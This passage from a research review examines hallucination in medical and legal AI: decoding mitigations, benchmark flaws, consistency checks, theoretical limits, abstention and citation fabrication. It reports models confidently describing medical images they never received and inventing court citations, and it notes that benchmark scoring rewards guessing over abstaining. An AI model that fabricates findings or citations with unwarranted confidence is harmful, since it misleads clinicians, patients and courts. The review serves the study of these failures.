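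A model can improve its CHAIR score by reporting fewer findings. Suppose a radiologist lists four findings, and the model lists five, of which three are right. Its CHAIR is 40% and its recall is 75%. If the model instead reports only its highest-confidence finding, and that finding is right, CHAIR falls to zero, as if hallucination had been eliminated. But recall falls to 25% because the report omits the patient's other three findings.

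| Method | LLaVA-Med: invented (%) | LLaVA-Med: recall (%) | LLaVA-Med 1.5: invented (%) | LLaVA-Med 1.5: recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mitigation | 20.9 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 13.3 |
| VCD | 20.2 | 24.2 | 21.1 | 14.0 |
| DoLa | 24.3 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 6.3 |
| OPERA | 16.4 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| AVISC | 22.2 | 31.3 | 19.2 | 11.8 |
| M3ID | 20.7 | 22.9 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| DAMRO | 19.3 | 31.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 |
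| PAI | 27.3 | 29.5 | 24.1 | 7.8 |

On LLaVA-Med, M3ID shows the trade-off on a small scale, with slightly fewer invented findings and lower recall. PAI instead raised both recall and the share of invented findings, the latter from 20.9% to 27.3%, probably because the model reported more real and invented findings. PAI had been one of the better methods on the yes/no questions, so results on short questions are a poor guide to a method's effect on reports.

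OPERA cut inventions to 16.4% and raised recall slightly, but on LLaVA-Med 1.5 inventions rose a little. OPERA's default settings made that model write nonsense, so Chang and colleagues had to change them. Only DAMRO improved both measures on both models, and its gains were modest.

Omissions are a bigger problem than invented findings throughout. Even with OPERA, LLaVA-Med left out almost three-quarters of the findings in the radiologists' reports. Without mitigation, CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, invented only 6.9% of its findings but still missed about two-thirds of what the radiologists reported.

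Adding new information about the image seems to improve reports more than reweighting what the model already has. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MAIRA-2, a model specialized for radiology reports. On a large set of chest X-rays, its F1 score for five common findings was 16.1. OPERA raised the score to 16.3, VCD to 19.2, and CCD, which consults a separate chest X-ray classifier, to 27.1. CCD's result is a relative improvement of 68%, but still a poor score out of 100. CCD's gain also varied a lot with the source of the images. On two other sets, it raised the score from 4.0 to 20.0 and from 13.5 to 14.8.

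### One method, different models

Kolli and colleagues compared VGS-Decoding with three older methods on 451 test questions from VQA-RAD. They used LLaVA-Med, CheXagent and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. The table gives each model's overall score.

| Method | LLaVA-Med | CheXagent | MedGemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 53.6 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| VCD | 47.7 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
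| DoLa | 47.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| OPERA | 49.1 | 47.7 | 58.3 |
| VGS-Decoding | 57.8 | 50.1 | 64.5 |

For LLaVA-Med, the three older methods lowered the overall score by 4.6 to 6.3 points, while VGS-Decoding raised it by 4.1. With VGS-Decoding, about four answers in ten are still wrong, though this figure is approximate because the overall score combines two measures. On closed questions, VGS-Decoding raised the number of correct answers from 173 to 183 out of 251. On open questions, the score is the share of words in the expected answer that also appear in the model's answer, and it rose from 34.5% to 38.9%. This measure doesn't penalize extra words, so a model that answers "left and right" gets full marks when the correct answer is "left".

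DoLa's effect depends on the model. It lowered LLaVA-Med's score by 6.3 points and raised MedGemma's by 7.1. Chang and colleagues also found that the effect varied by model. On their chest X-ray questions, DoLa raised LLaVA-Med's score by 2.5 points and lowered that of LLaVA-NeXT 13B, a general model, by 5.3.

VGS-Decoding improved all three models, and did so again on a second test with 13,121 questions. On that second test, it raised MedGemma's score from 43.2 to 52.3, but CheXagent's only from 57.8 to 57.9. Kolli and colleagues had expected little change for CheXagent because its developers trained it on images from the same source. On VQA-RAD, CheXagent gained 0.9 points, or about four questions, which could easily be due to chance.

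Results also differ between studies of the same model. Lu and colleagues found that VCD and OPERA improved LLaVA-Med on SLAKE by 0.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. In the CMID tests on a different dataset, VQA-RAD, VCD had almost no effect on closed questions and lowered the score on open ones by 3.8 points. Lu and colleagues' own region-based method raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions from 62.5% to 73.3%, but lowered its recall on open questions from 39.6% to 36.5%.

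Even the baseline scores differ between the two papers. With plain greedy decoding, LLaVA-Med answered 68.9% of VQA-RAD's closed questions correctly in Kolli and colleagues' test, while LLaVA-Med 1.5 answered 62.9% correctly in the CMID test. The two teams counted different numbers of questions as closed and may have used different versions of the model, but the six-point gap is larger than most of the gains in either paper.

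Each of these new methods did best in a comparison that its own developers ran. The developers generally used the older methods' default settings, which other researchers had chosen for ordinary photographs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Further training seems to leave the older methods with even less to add. Chang, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation*, lightly retrained LLaVA-Med 1.5 and another medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, and then applied the seven methods from MedHEval. They measured each model on eight sets of questions. In none of the 16 comparisons did any of the seven beat the better of greedy decoding and beam search by more than 1.6 points. (The scores for VCD and DAMRO match to two decimals on every set, which may be a copying error.)

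### Old models and newer ones

Most of these results come from models that are small or well behind current ones. Cao and Peng (2026) give a sense of the gap in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*. They asked ten models, with no mitigation, 1,000 questions about CT, MRI, chest X-ray, ECG and pathology images. A quarter of the questions were ordinary, and the rest contained a trap, such as an image of the wrong type or a false claim about the patient.

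LLaVA-Med got 7.5% right, and the small version of MedGemma got 27.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general model of about the same size as LLaVA-Med, got 72.9%. The traps account for much of the gap, but LLaVA-Med also trailed Qwen3-VL-8B on the ordinary questions, 22.8% to 62.8%.

A four-point gain on LLaVA-Med is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would affect Qwen3-VL-8B. The newer model may make fewer of the errors that the method corrects, or the method may disrupt it more easily. Qwen3-VL-8B does still have errors to fix. When a question explicitly suggested a false clinical claim, it answered correctly only 38.0% of the time, the best result of the ten.

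None of the medical comparisons above tests a mitigation method on a current commercial model. The newest general-purpose models in any of the decoding tests here are Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, both from 2025. Those tests used ordinary photographs, and their results weaken the case for contrastive decoding.

### What contrastive decoding actually changes

Much of the original support for contrastive decoding came from POPE, a test made up of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the correct answer "yes". In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that visual contrastive decoding (VCD) raises POPE scores without reducing hallucination. On one part of the test, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from the general model LLaVA-1.5 from 39.2% to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where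 the share was already 54.0%, VCD raised it to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues traced the shift to the noisy image. When noise obscures the picture, the model tends to answer "no". Subtracting its output on the noisy image therefore makes "yes" more likely, whether or not the object is there. Telling the model to answer "yes" where possible produced gains similar to VCD's.

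A shift like this could do harm in a clinic, where most findings are absent from most images. Suppose it makes a model catch another 10% of the findings that are present and raise false alarms on another 5% of those that are absent. On a test of 1,000 questions, half of them about findings that are present, the model gains 50 correct answers and loses 25. If only 50 of the 1,000 findings are present, it gains 5 and loses about 48.

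VCD's plausibility cut-off can also create an apparent gain when the baseline samples words at random. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model is asked about a phone that isn't in the picture and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Random sampling gets this wrong about one time in eleven. The cut-off, here 9.1%, removes "yes", so the model always answers "no". Greedy decoding would have given the same answer without a second run.

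*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the critique to image descriptions. With random sampling, 31.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions contained an invented object. VCD reduced this to 28.8%, the cut-off alone to 23.5%, and greedy decoding to 22.8%. Greedy decoding also gave the lowest rate for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3. When the researchers replaced VCD's correction with random numbers of a similar size and kept the cut-off, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 57.2% under VCD.

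They also found that VCD pushed 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5's wrong "yes" answers on POPE further toward "yes". Adding the same constant to every answer, regardless of the image, gave 86.9% accuracy, which was higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods they tested.

This is strong evidence against VCD on ordinary photographs, at least for models of this size, and it fits the medical results, where VCD rarely helped. Its implications for VGS-Decoding are less clear. Kolli and colleagues compared their method with greedy decoding, so the cut-off effect can't explain their gain. A shift toward "yes" could explain some of the improvement on closed questions, but VCD should push answers in the same direction, and it lowered closed-question accuracy for all three models. Perhaps VCD pushed them too far. The share of "yes" answers with and without each method would help settle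 this, but the results table doesn't give it. VGS-Decoding's gain on open questions is harder to explain as a shift toward "yes".

### High scores without the image

All of these comparisons assume that a model needs the image to answer the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

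The invented images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. If an upload fails, a patient could receive an urgent diagnosis based on an image the model never received.

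They then ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without images. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them.

Some of this is luck, since random guessing gets 20% on a test with five options and 50% on a yes/no test. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. But luck can't explain a score of 44% on MicroVQA, which has at most five options per question.

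ReXVQA is a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on its public questions, without the images. On a held-out test, the model beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists is unfair, because the model had trained on more than half a million similar questions and they hadn't. But it shows that a model can get a top score on this benchmark without being able to read X-rays, so the wording and structure of the questions must give away many of the answers.

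The compromised questions are hard to remove. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, so the usual check for questions that models can answer without the image probably misses some. They instead discard every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

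This rule probably overcorrects. If three models guessed at random among five options, it would discard 49% of the questions even if the wording gave no clue to the answer ($1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$). It also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved, not as absolute measures.

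VQA-RAD, which Kolli and colleagues used, is one of the six benchmarks. A gain there could mean that the model reads images better, favors the more common answer, or uses cues in the wording better. Comparing scores with and without images helps separate the first explanation from the other two. For example, a model might score 54% with images and 44% without them before mitigation, and 58% and 50% afterwards. The reported gain would be four points, but the images' contribution would have dropped from ten points to eight.

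Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting this difference routinely. The main results for MedHEval and VGS-Decoding don't include scores without images, so readers can't tell how much of the gains came from the images.

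## Why do some hallucinations survive every inference-time method?

Some hallucinations survive because the system never had the information needed to answer correctly. Others survive because the model makes the same mistake every time, so comparing its answers or asking it to review them doesn't reveal the mistake. Two theoretical results are both compatible with systems that rarely hallucinate or that abstain, although people cite them as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

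### Misused and missing information

The research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, includes an example of each kind of error. In one, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The prompt contained all the information the model needed, but language models read tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counted correctly by spelling out the word first.

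DeepSeek-V3 also gave wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. The correct date is in autumn. If a model hasn't learned the date, changing how it chooses among 365 dates only produces a different guess.

Decoding and attention methods can help when the model has the information it needs but fails to use it. This was probably GPT-4o's problem with the rotated CT slices, since it read positions well once the organ names were removed. These methods can't help when the information is missing, whether it is a fact the model never learned, a fracture that the image doesn't show, or a patient history that nobody put in the prompt.

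Suppose 100 patients have chest X-rays that look identical to a model, and the prompts are identical too. Seventy have pneumonia and 30 have fluid from heart failure. If the model must name one cause for each patient, a decoding method could reduce its average error rate to 30%, but no lower. Adding a sentence about each patient's symptoms to the prompt might separate many of the cases.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested the effect of adding clinical context to the prompt. Hallucinations appeared in 81.4% of 1,260 assessments without context and 67.4% of 1,260 with it. (The text also gives 83.5% for the first figure, but the counts match 81.4%.) Nearly all the hallucinations involved invented findings. The models were old, including Gemini 2.0, so the drop matters more than the rates. Some of the drop may have come from the models guessing better what the image was likely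 to show, rather than reading it better.

### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling several answers exposes guesses but misses errors that the model repeats. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts give it is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ agree on the error}) = q^k$$

Ten attempts all produce the same error about six times in a million when $q = 0.3$, and about 60% of the time when $q = 0.95$.

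Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple form of sampling on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The table gives shares of all questions, and the share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores.

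| Model | Wrong before (%) | Wrong after (%) | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 9 | 71 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 14 | 49 | 42 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 15 | 49 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 37 | 34 |

These are large reductions for a check that takes so little compute, but about a third of the wrong answers survived for three of the models and two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined to answer about a third of the questions before the check, so perhaps fewer of its remaining errors were guesses. A third or fourth sample would catch some of the surviving errors, those where the first two samples agreed by chance.

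*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. It finds that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or more. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on self-consistent errors. If the trend with model size holds for current models, sampling will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

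Majority voting has the same weakness, because a wrong answer that a model gives consistently can win the vote. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) points this out and proposes pooling answers from different models. This is promising because, according to *Too Consistent to Detect*, self-consistent errors often differ between models. A detector that also used a second model's internal states detected these errors significantly better. But models trained on the same mistaken sources can still give the same wrong answer.

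### Checkers that share the model's mistakes

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. A checker that misses 20% of errors, whatever their cause, leaves 20. Now suppose the checker is the same model, and 60 of the 100 errors come from false facts it learned in training. It approves those 60 and misses 20% of the other 40, which leaves 68. Tests that used only errors with other causes would still show it catching 80%.

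*HalluScan* (2026) notes that a detector based on a judge model inherits that model's tendency to hallucinate. Telling a model to abstain when the evidence is weak has a similar problem. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues that such instructions are unreliable when the model's self-assessment is part of the failure. It adds a separate gate that blocks an answer when a score passes a threshold, but the gate can also fail if the score misses the error.

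Training a model to admit its errors doesn't seem to solve this either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) discusses an experiment in which models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. The paper's explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally as an error.

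With images, errors can start before the language model writes anything. If the vision encoder loses a faint fracture line when it turns the picture into numbers, every later check that uses those numbers will miss the fracture too. Encoding an enlarged crop of the same area may help, because it can preserve detail that the first pass lost.

### Four places where retrieval can fail

RAG can supply information that the model's weights lack, but only if several steps all work. For example, a doctor might ask a hospital's AI assistant what dose of a drug to give a patient who has poor kidney function and also takes a second drug.

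1. **Find.** The search has to locate the relevant guidance. It may miss a passage that says "renal impairment" instead of "kidney function", or the hospital may never have added the document.
2. **Select.** The search may return 20 passages when the prompt has room for five. An outdated guideline can rank above the current one.
3. **Read.** The model has to take the dose from the correct row of a table. It may copy the wrong row, or write the standard dose it learned in training.
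4. **Synthesise.** The model has to combine the kidney rule with a rule about the second drug from another passage. It can quote both correctly and still reach the wrong dose.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 81% of the time ($0.95^4$). A failure at either of the first two steps leaves information missing from the prompt, so better decoding can't repair it. When either of the last two steps fails, the model has the information but misuses it. Nearly all the passages cited in CliniCARE-Bench were real, so its low rates of citation support reflect these later failures.

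OpenAI's paper says that search and reasoning "are not panaceas", partly because common scoring rules reward a guess even when the search finds nothing useful, and partly because search may not help with miscalculations such as miscounting the letters in a word. Yona and colleagues add that a model with search tools must decide when to search and how to weigh a retrieved passage against what it already learned, and that current search agents do this poorly. Similar failures occur in commercial legal research tools.

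### Why true training data still produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues first argued in the 2025 paper that even a model trained only on true text can write false statements, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

Divide all plausible statements into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$. Then build a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misclassifies and $\text{err}$ the probability that it generates an error. Then

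$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share of the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining should make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof handles the test's two kinds of mistakes separately:

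- **False statements above the cut-off.** The model generates each of these with a probability above $1/|E|$, while each makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. They therefore contribute at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.
- **Valid statements below the cut-off.** A calibrated model must give statements below the cut-off the same total probability that they have in the training distribution. The valid ones can absorb at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, so the rest falls on errors.

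If one person's birthday is absent from the training data and "I don't know" is not an option, there are 364 wrong answers and one right one. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess is wrong.

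The next step is to estimate how many facts are absent. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate $sr$, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This builds on a method from Alan Turing. If many birthdays in a large sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, they prove that with at least 99% probability

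$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. They summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is a good approximation only for large $N$. With $\delta = 0$, the formula gives about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

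The result suggests that models are more likely to hallucinate about a rare drug interaction, which may appear in only one case report, than about the standard dose of a common drug, which appears in many documents. But repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that models often invent references to publications, even though such references usually appear many times, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Citations to court cases may have the same problem.

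*Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", which are models fresh from pretraining. A system that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. By the theorem, a model that makes no errors must be poorly calibrated, as measured by $\delta$, and later training can worsen calibration in this sense. The theorem's lower bound on errors therefore doesn't give an error rate for any deployed assistant.

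*Innovation* (2026) examines the framework of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, and even a correct new inference about a patient would count as a hallucination.

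### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular tests work against this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave little.

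They propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. GPT-5-mini again made far fewer errors but scored lower, at 16.0% against 20.6%. When the researchers told both models in the prompt that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

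Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer helps, but not enough. The four models in the earlier table abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the agreement check, all of them had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. A deployer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" should expect some answers well below that standard.

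### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory instead of statistics. They treat a language model as a program that takes and returns text. It trains on questions paired with correct answers from a function $f$, which can be any function a computer can calculate. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, however many examples it trains on, it still gets at least one question wrong.

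Their proof constructs an $f$ that defeats the model. List every possible question in order. Let version 0 of the model be the untrained one, version 1 the model after one example, and so on. Now set the correct answer to question $i$ to be anything other than what version $i$ says:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Version 1 | no | **yes** | no |
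| Version 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every version is wrong about at least one question, however long the list. To make each version wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to question $i$ so that it differs from the answers of all versions up to $i$. They act like an examiner who waits for a student's answer and then declares a different one correct.

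The facts of medicine and law don't depend on a model's answers in this way. The theorem shows that every model fails to learn some computable functions, but it doesn't show that drug doses or filing deadlines are among them. It also assumes that every question has one fixed answer and that the model learns only from question-and-answer pairs. Xu and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't apply once a system gets outside knowledge in another way, such as from a database, so it doesn't cover RAG.

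"Hallucination is Inevitable" concludes that language models can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. That may be wise advice, but the paper's proof gives it little support. The same argument applies to any program that learns from examples, and it doesn't show how often a model errs on the questions people actually ask. A related corollary is that a model can't eliminate all of its own hallucinations, but self-checking could still remove most of them.

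*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose 99.9% of the questions hospital staff ask come from a long but finite list, and the model answers everything on the list correctly. Its error rate is then at most 0.1%, even if it fails on every other question.

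This reply is correct, but it requires enough good training data and a suitable learning algorithm. The singleton result explains why these conditions are hard to meet for rare facts. So Xu and colleagues' theorem allows a very low error rate, but the reply doesn't show that any existing system has one.

### The price of abstaining

The simplest objection to claims that hallucinations are inevitable is that a system can decline to answer. OpenAI makes this objection, while accepting that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Work from 2026 examines how much a system has to give up to avoid hallucinating this way.

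Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a system that can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". It can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so its usefulness depends on how many questions it can safely answer. No program that always responds can say "yes" to every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement the theory can disprove. A system that always responds and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or disprove.

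Imamura notes that this obstacle disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and that the theorem doesn't estimate real error rates. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite set of questions, because a program could in principle store every answer. Most clinical and legal uses probably run into more ordinary limits first.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) draws on a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that, if they answer a question correctly, also answer every rewording of it correctly. If such a system always answers, it will hallucinate infinitely often on some types of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. It can again avoid this by saying "I don't know". The paper doesn't claim that current models reason this consistently across rewordings.

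In practice, the main difficulty is knowing which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues find that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of the studies they review, GPT-4, now an old model, reached at most 0.79 on medical questions.

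In a simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. For 1,000 questions, that means withholding 390 of 750 correct answers. The share of correct answers withheld was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give doubtful answers with an honest statement of uncertainty than abstain. This keeps useful information, such as a possible diagnosis that a doctor could check. But hedging and abstaining both depend on the model being uncertain, so neither catches errors it makes confidently. Yona and colleagues say that only expanding the model's knowledge can fix those errors.

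## Why can a lower error rate still be too high?

The harm an AI system does depends on more than its error rate. It also depends on how often people use the system, how many of its errors someone catches, and how much damage the rest do:

$$H = N \times p \times (1-c) \times S$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm, $N$ is the number of uses, $p$ is the error rate, $c$ is the catch rate (the share of errors that a reviewer notices and corrects), and $S$ is the average harm from an uncaught error.

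Suppose hospital staff ask an assistant 10,000 questions a month, 4% of the answers are wrong, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors, so 100 get through. If a mitigation method halves the error rate and staff then ask twice as many questions, 100 errors still get through. If staff also check less carefully because the assistant seems more reliable, and catch only half of the errors, 200 get through. The lower error rate has not made the hospital safer, though the extra use may bring enough benefit to justify the errors.

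In law, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of court filings, so the work of checking them could grow even if error rates fall. Newer ChatGPT models also put more citations in each document and choose more obscure cases, which are harder to verify.

The errors may be getting harder to catch. *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content*, an article from the think tank AEI, quotes a US appeals court as saying that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". Checking that the case exists won't expose these errors.

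Nobody can yet apply the formula to legal AI with reliable numbers. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely people are to catch them.

Averages can also mislead, because serious errors may be harder to catch than trivial ones. For example, a system might make 90 minor errors (1 unit of harm each, 90% caught) and 10 serious ones (100 units each, 20% caught). The average catch rate is 83%, which leaves 17 errors uncaught. Multiplying those by the average harm of 10.9 units per error gives a total of about 185. The true total is 809, because eight of the ten serious errors get through. $S$ therefore has to be the average for uncaught errors.

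### Twenty citations in one brief

If each of $n$ statements has an independent probability $p$ of being false, the chance that a document contains at least one false statement is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Liu and colleagues found that the best ChatGPT model they tested fabricated 1.23% of its citations, and the newer GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. At these rates, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication with the first model and a 74% chance with GPT-5.1. Halving GPT-5.1's rate would lower its 74% to 49%, but at that halved rate a brief with 40 citations would still have a 74% chance. To keep the risk for a 20-citation brief at 1%, a model could fabricate only about one citation in 2,000.

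In practice, errors tend to cluster. Cronkite News (2025) describes an Arizona brief in which a judge found that 12 of the 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Even if one citation in five were bad, only about one in 20,000 briefs of that length would contain at least 12 bad citations if errors were independent. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* mentions a Texas brief with only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied. News reports tend to feature extreme examples, but a larger dataset also suggests that errors cluster.

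In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used software to flag suspicious references in 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences, then checked the flagged papers by hand. Most flags were false alarms. Of the papers with one flag, 5.5% contained a reference that didn't exist. Of those with four flags, 61% did, compared with the roughly 20% expected if every flag had the same independent chance of being right. Some of this clustering probably occurs because some authors check their references and others don't.

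Clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them in fewer documents. At a fabrication rate of 6.57%, a 20-citation brief contains 1.3 fabrications on average. If fabrications always came in batches of ten, only 13% of briefs would have any, but those briefs would be far worse. They would also be easier to catch. Properly checking three random citations in the Arizona brief would expose a bad one 96% of the time, while the same check on a brief with one bad citation out of 20 would find it 15% of the time. Documents with so few bad citations seem to be common, because about two-thirds of the affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found had only one or two flagged references.

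### Severe errors and unusual patients

A method can raise accuracy while increasing dangerous errors. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to real harm, delay or major mismanagement. The researchers compared ordinary retrieval with a system that searched and reasoned in several steps.

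| | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Multi-step retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (%) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| High-risk errors (%) | 12.0 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Confident dangerous errors (%) | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

Multi-step retrieval gave the most correct answers, but it also produced slightly more high-risk errors than ordinary retrieval. These errors made up 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 40% for ordinary retrieval. A hospital that chose between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the more dangerous one.

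The errors were also concentrated in particular questions. Without retrieval, 15 of the 200 questions drew high-risk errors from more than half the models. On one question, all 34 models answered incorrectly, and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer. A patient whose case resembled that question would be in danger with almost any of these models, whatever its average accuracy. The test used models that run locally rather than the leading commercial ones, whose error rates may differ.

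An average error rate can also hide higher rates for patients with unusual conditions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reviews a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Suppose 90% of requests concern depression and 10% concern a condition with a 28% rate. Halving the error rate for depression alone would cut the overall rate from 8.2% to 5.5% without helping anyone with the rarer condition. Obscure areas of law may have the same problem. Naser also found that all ten models tested invented more references when asked for recent work than for classic work, which is worrying for lawyers who need the latest decisions.

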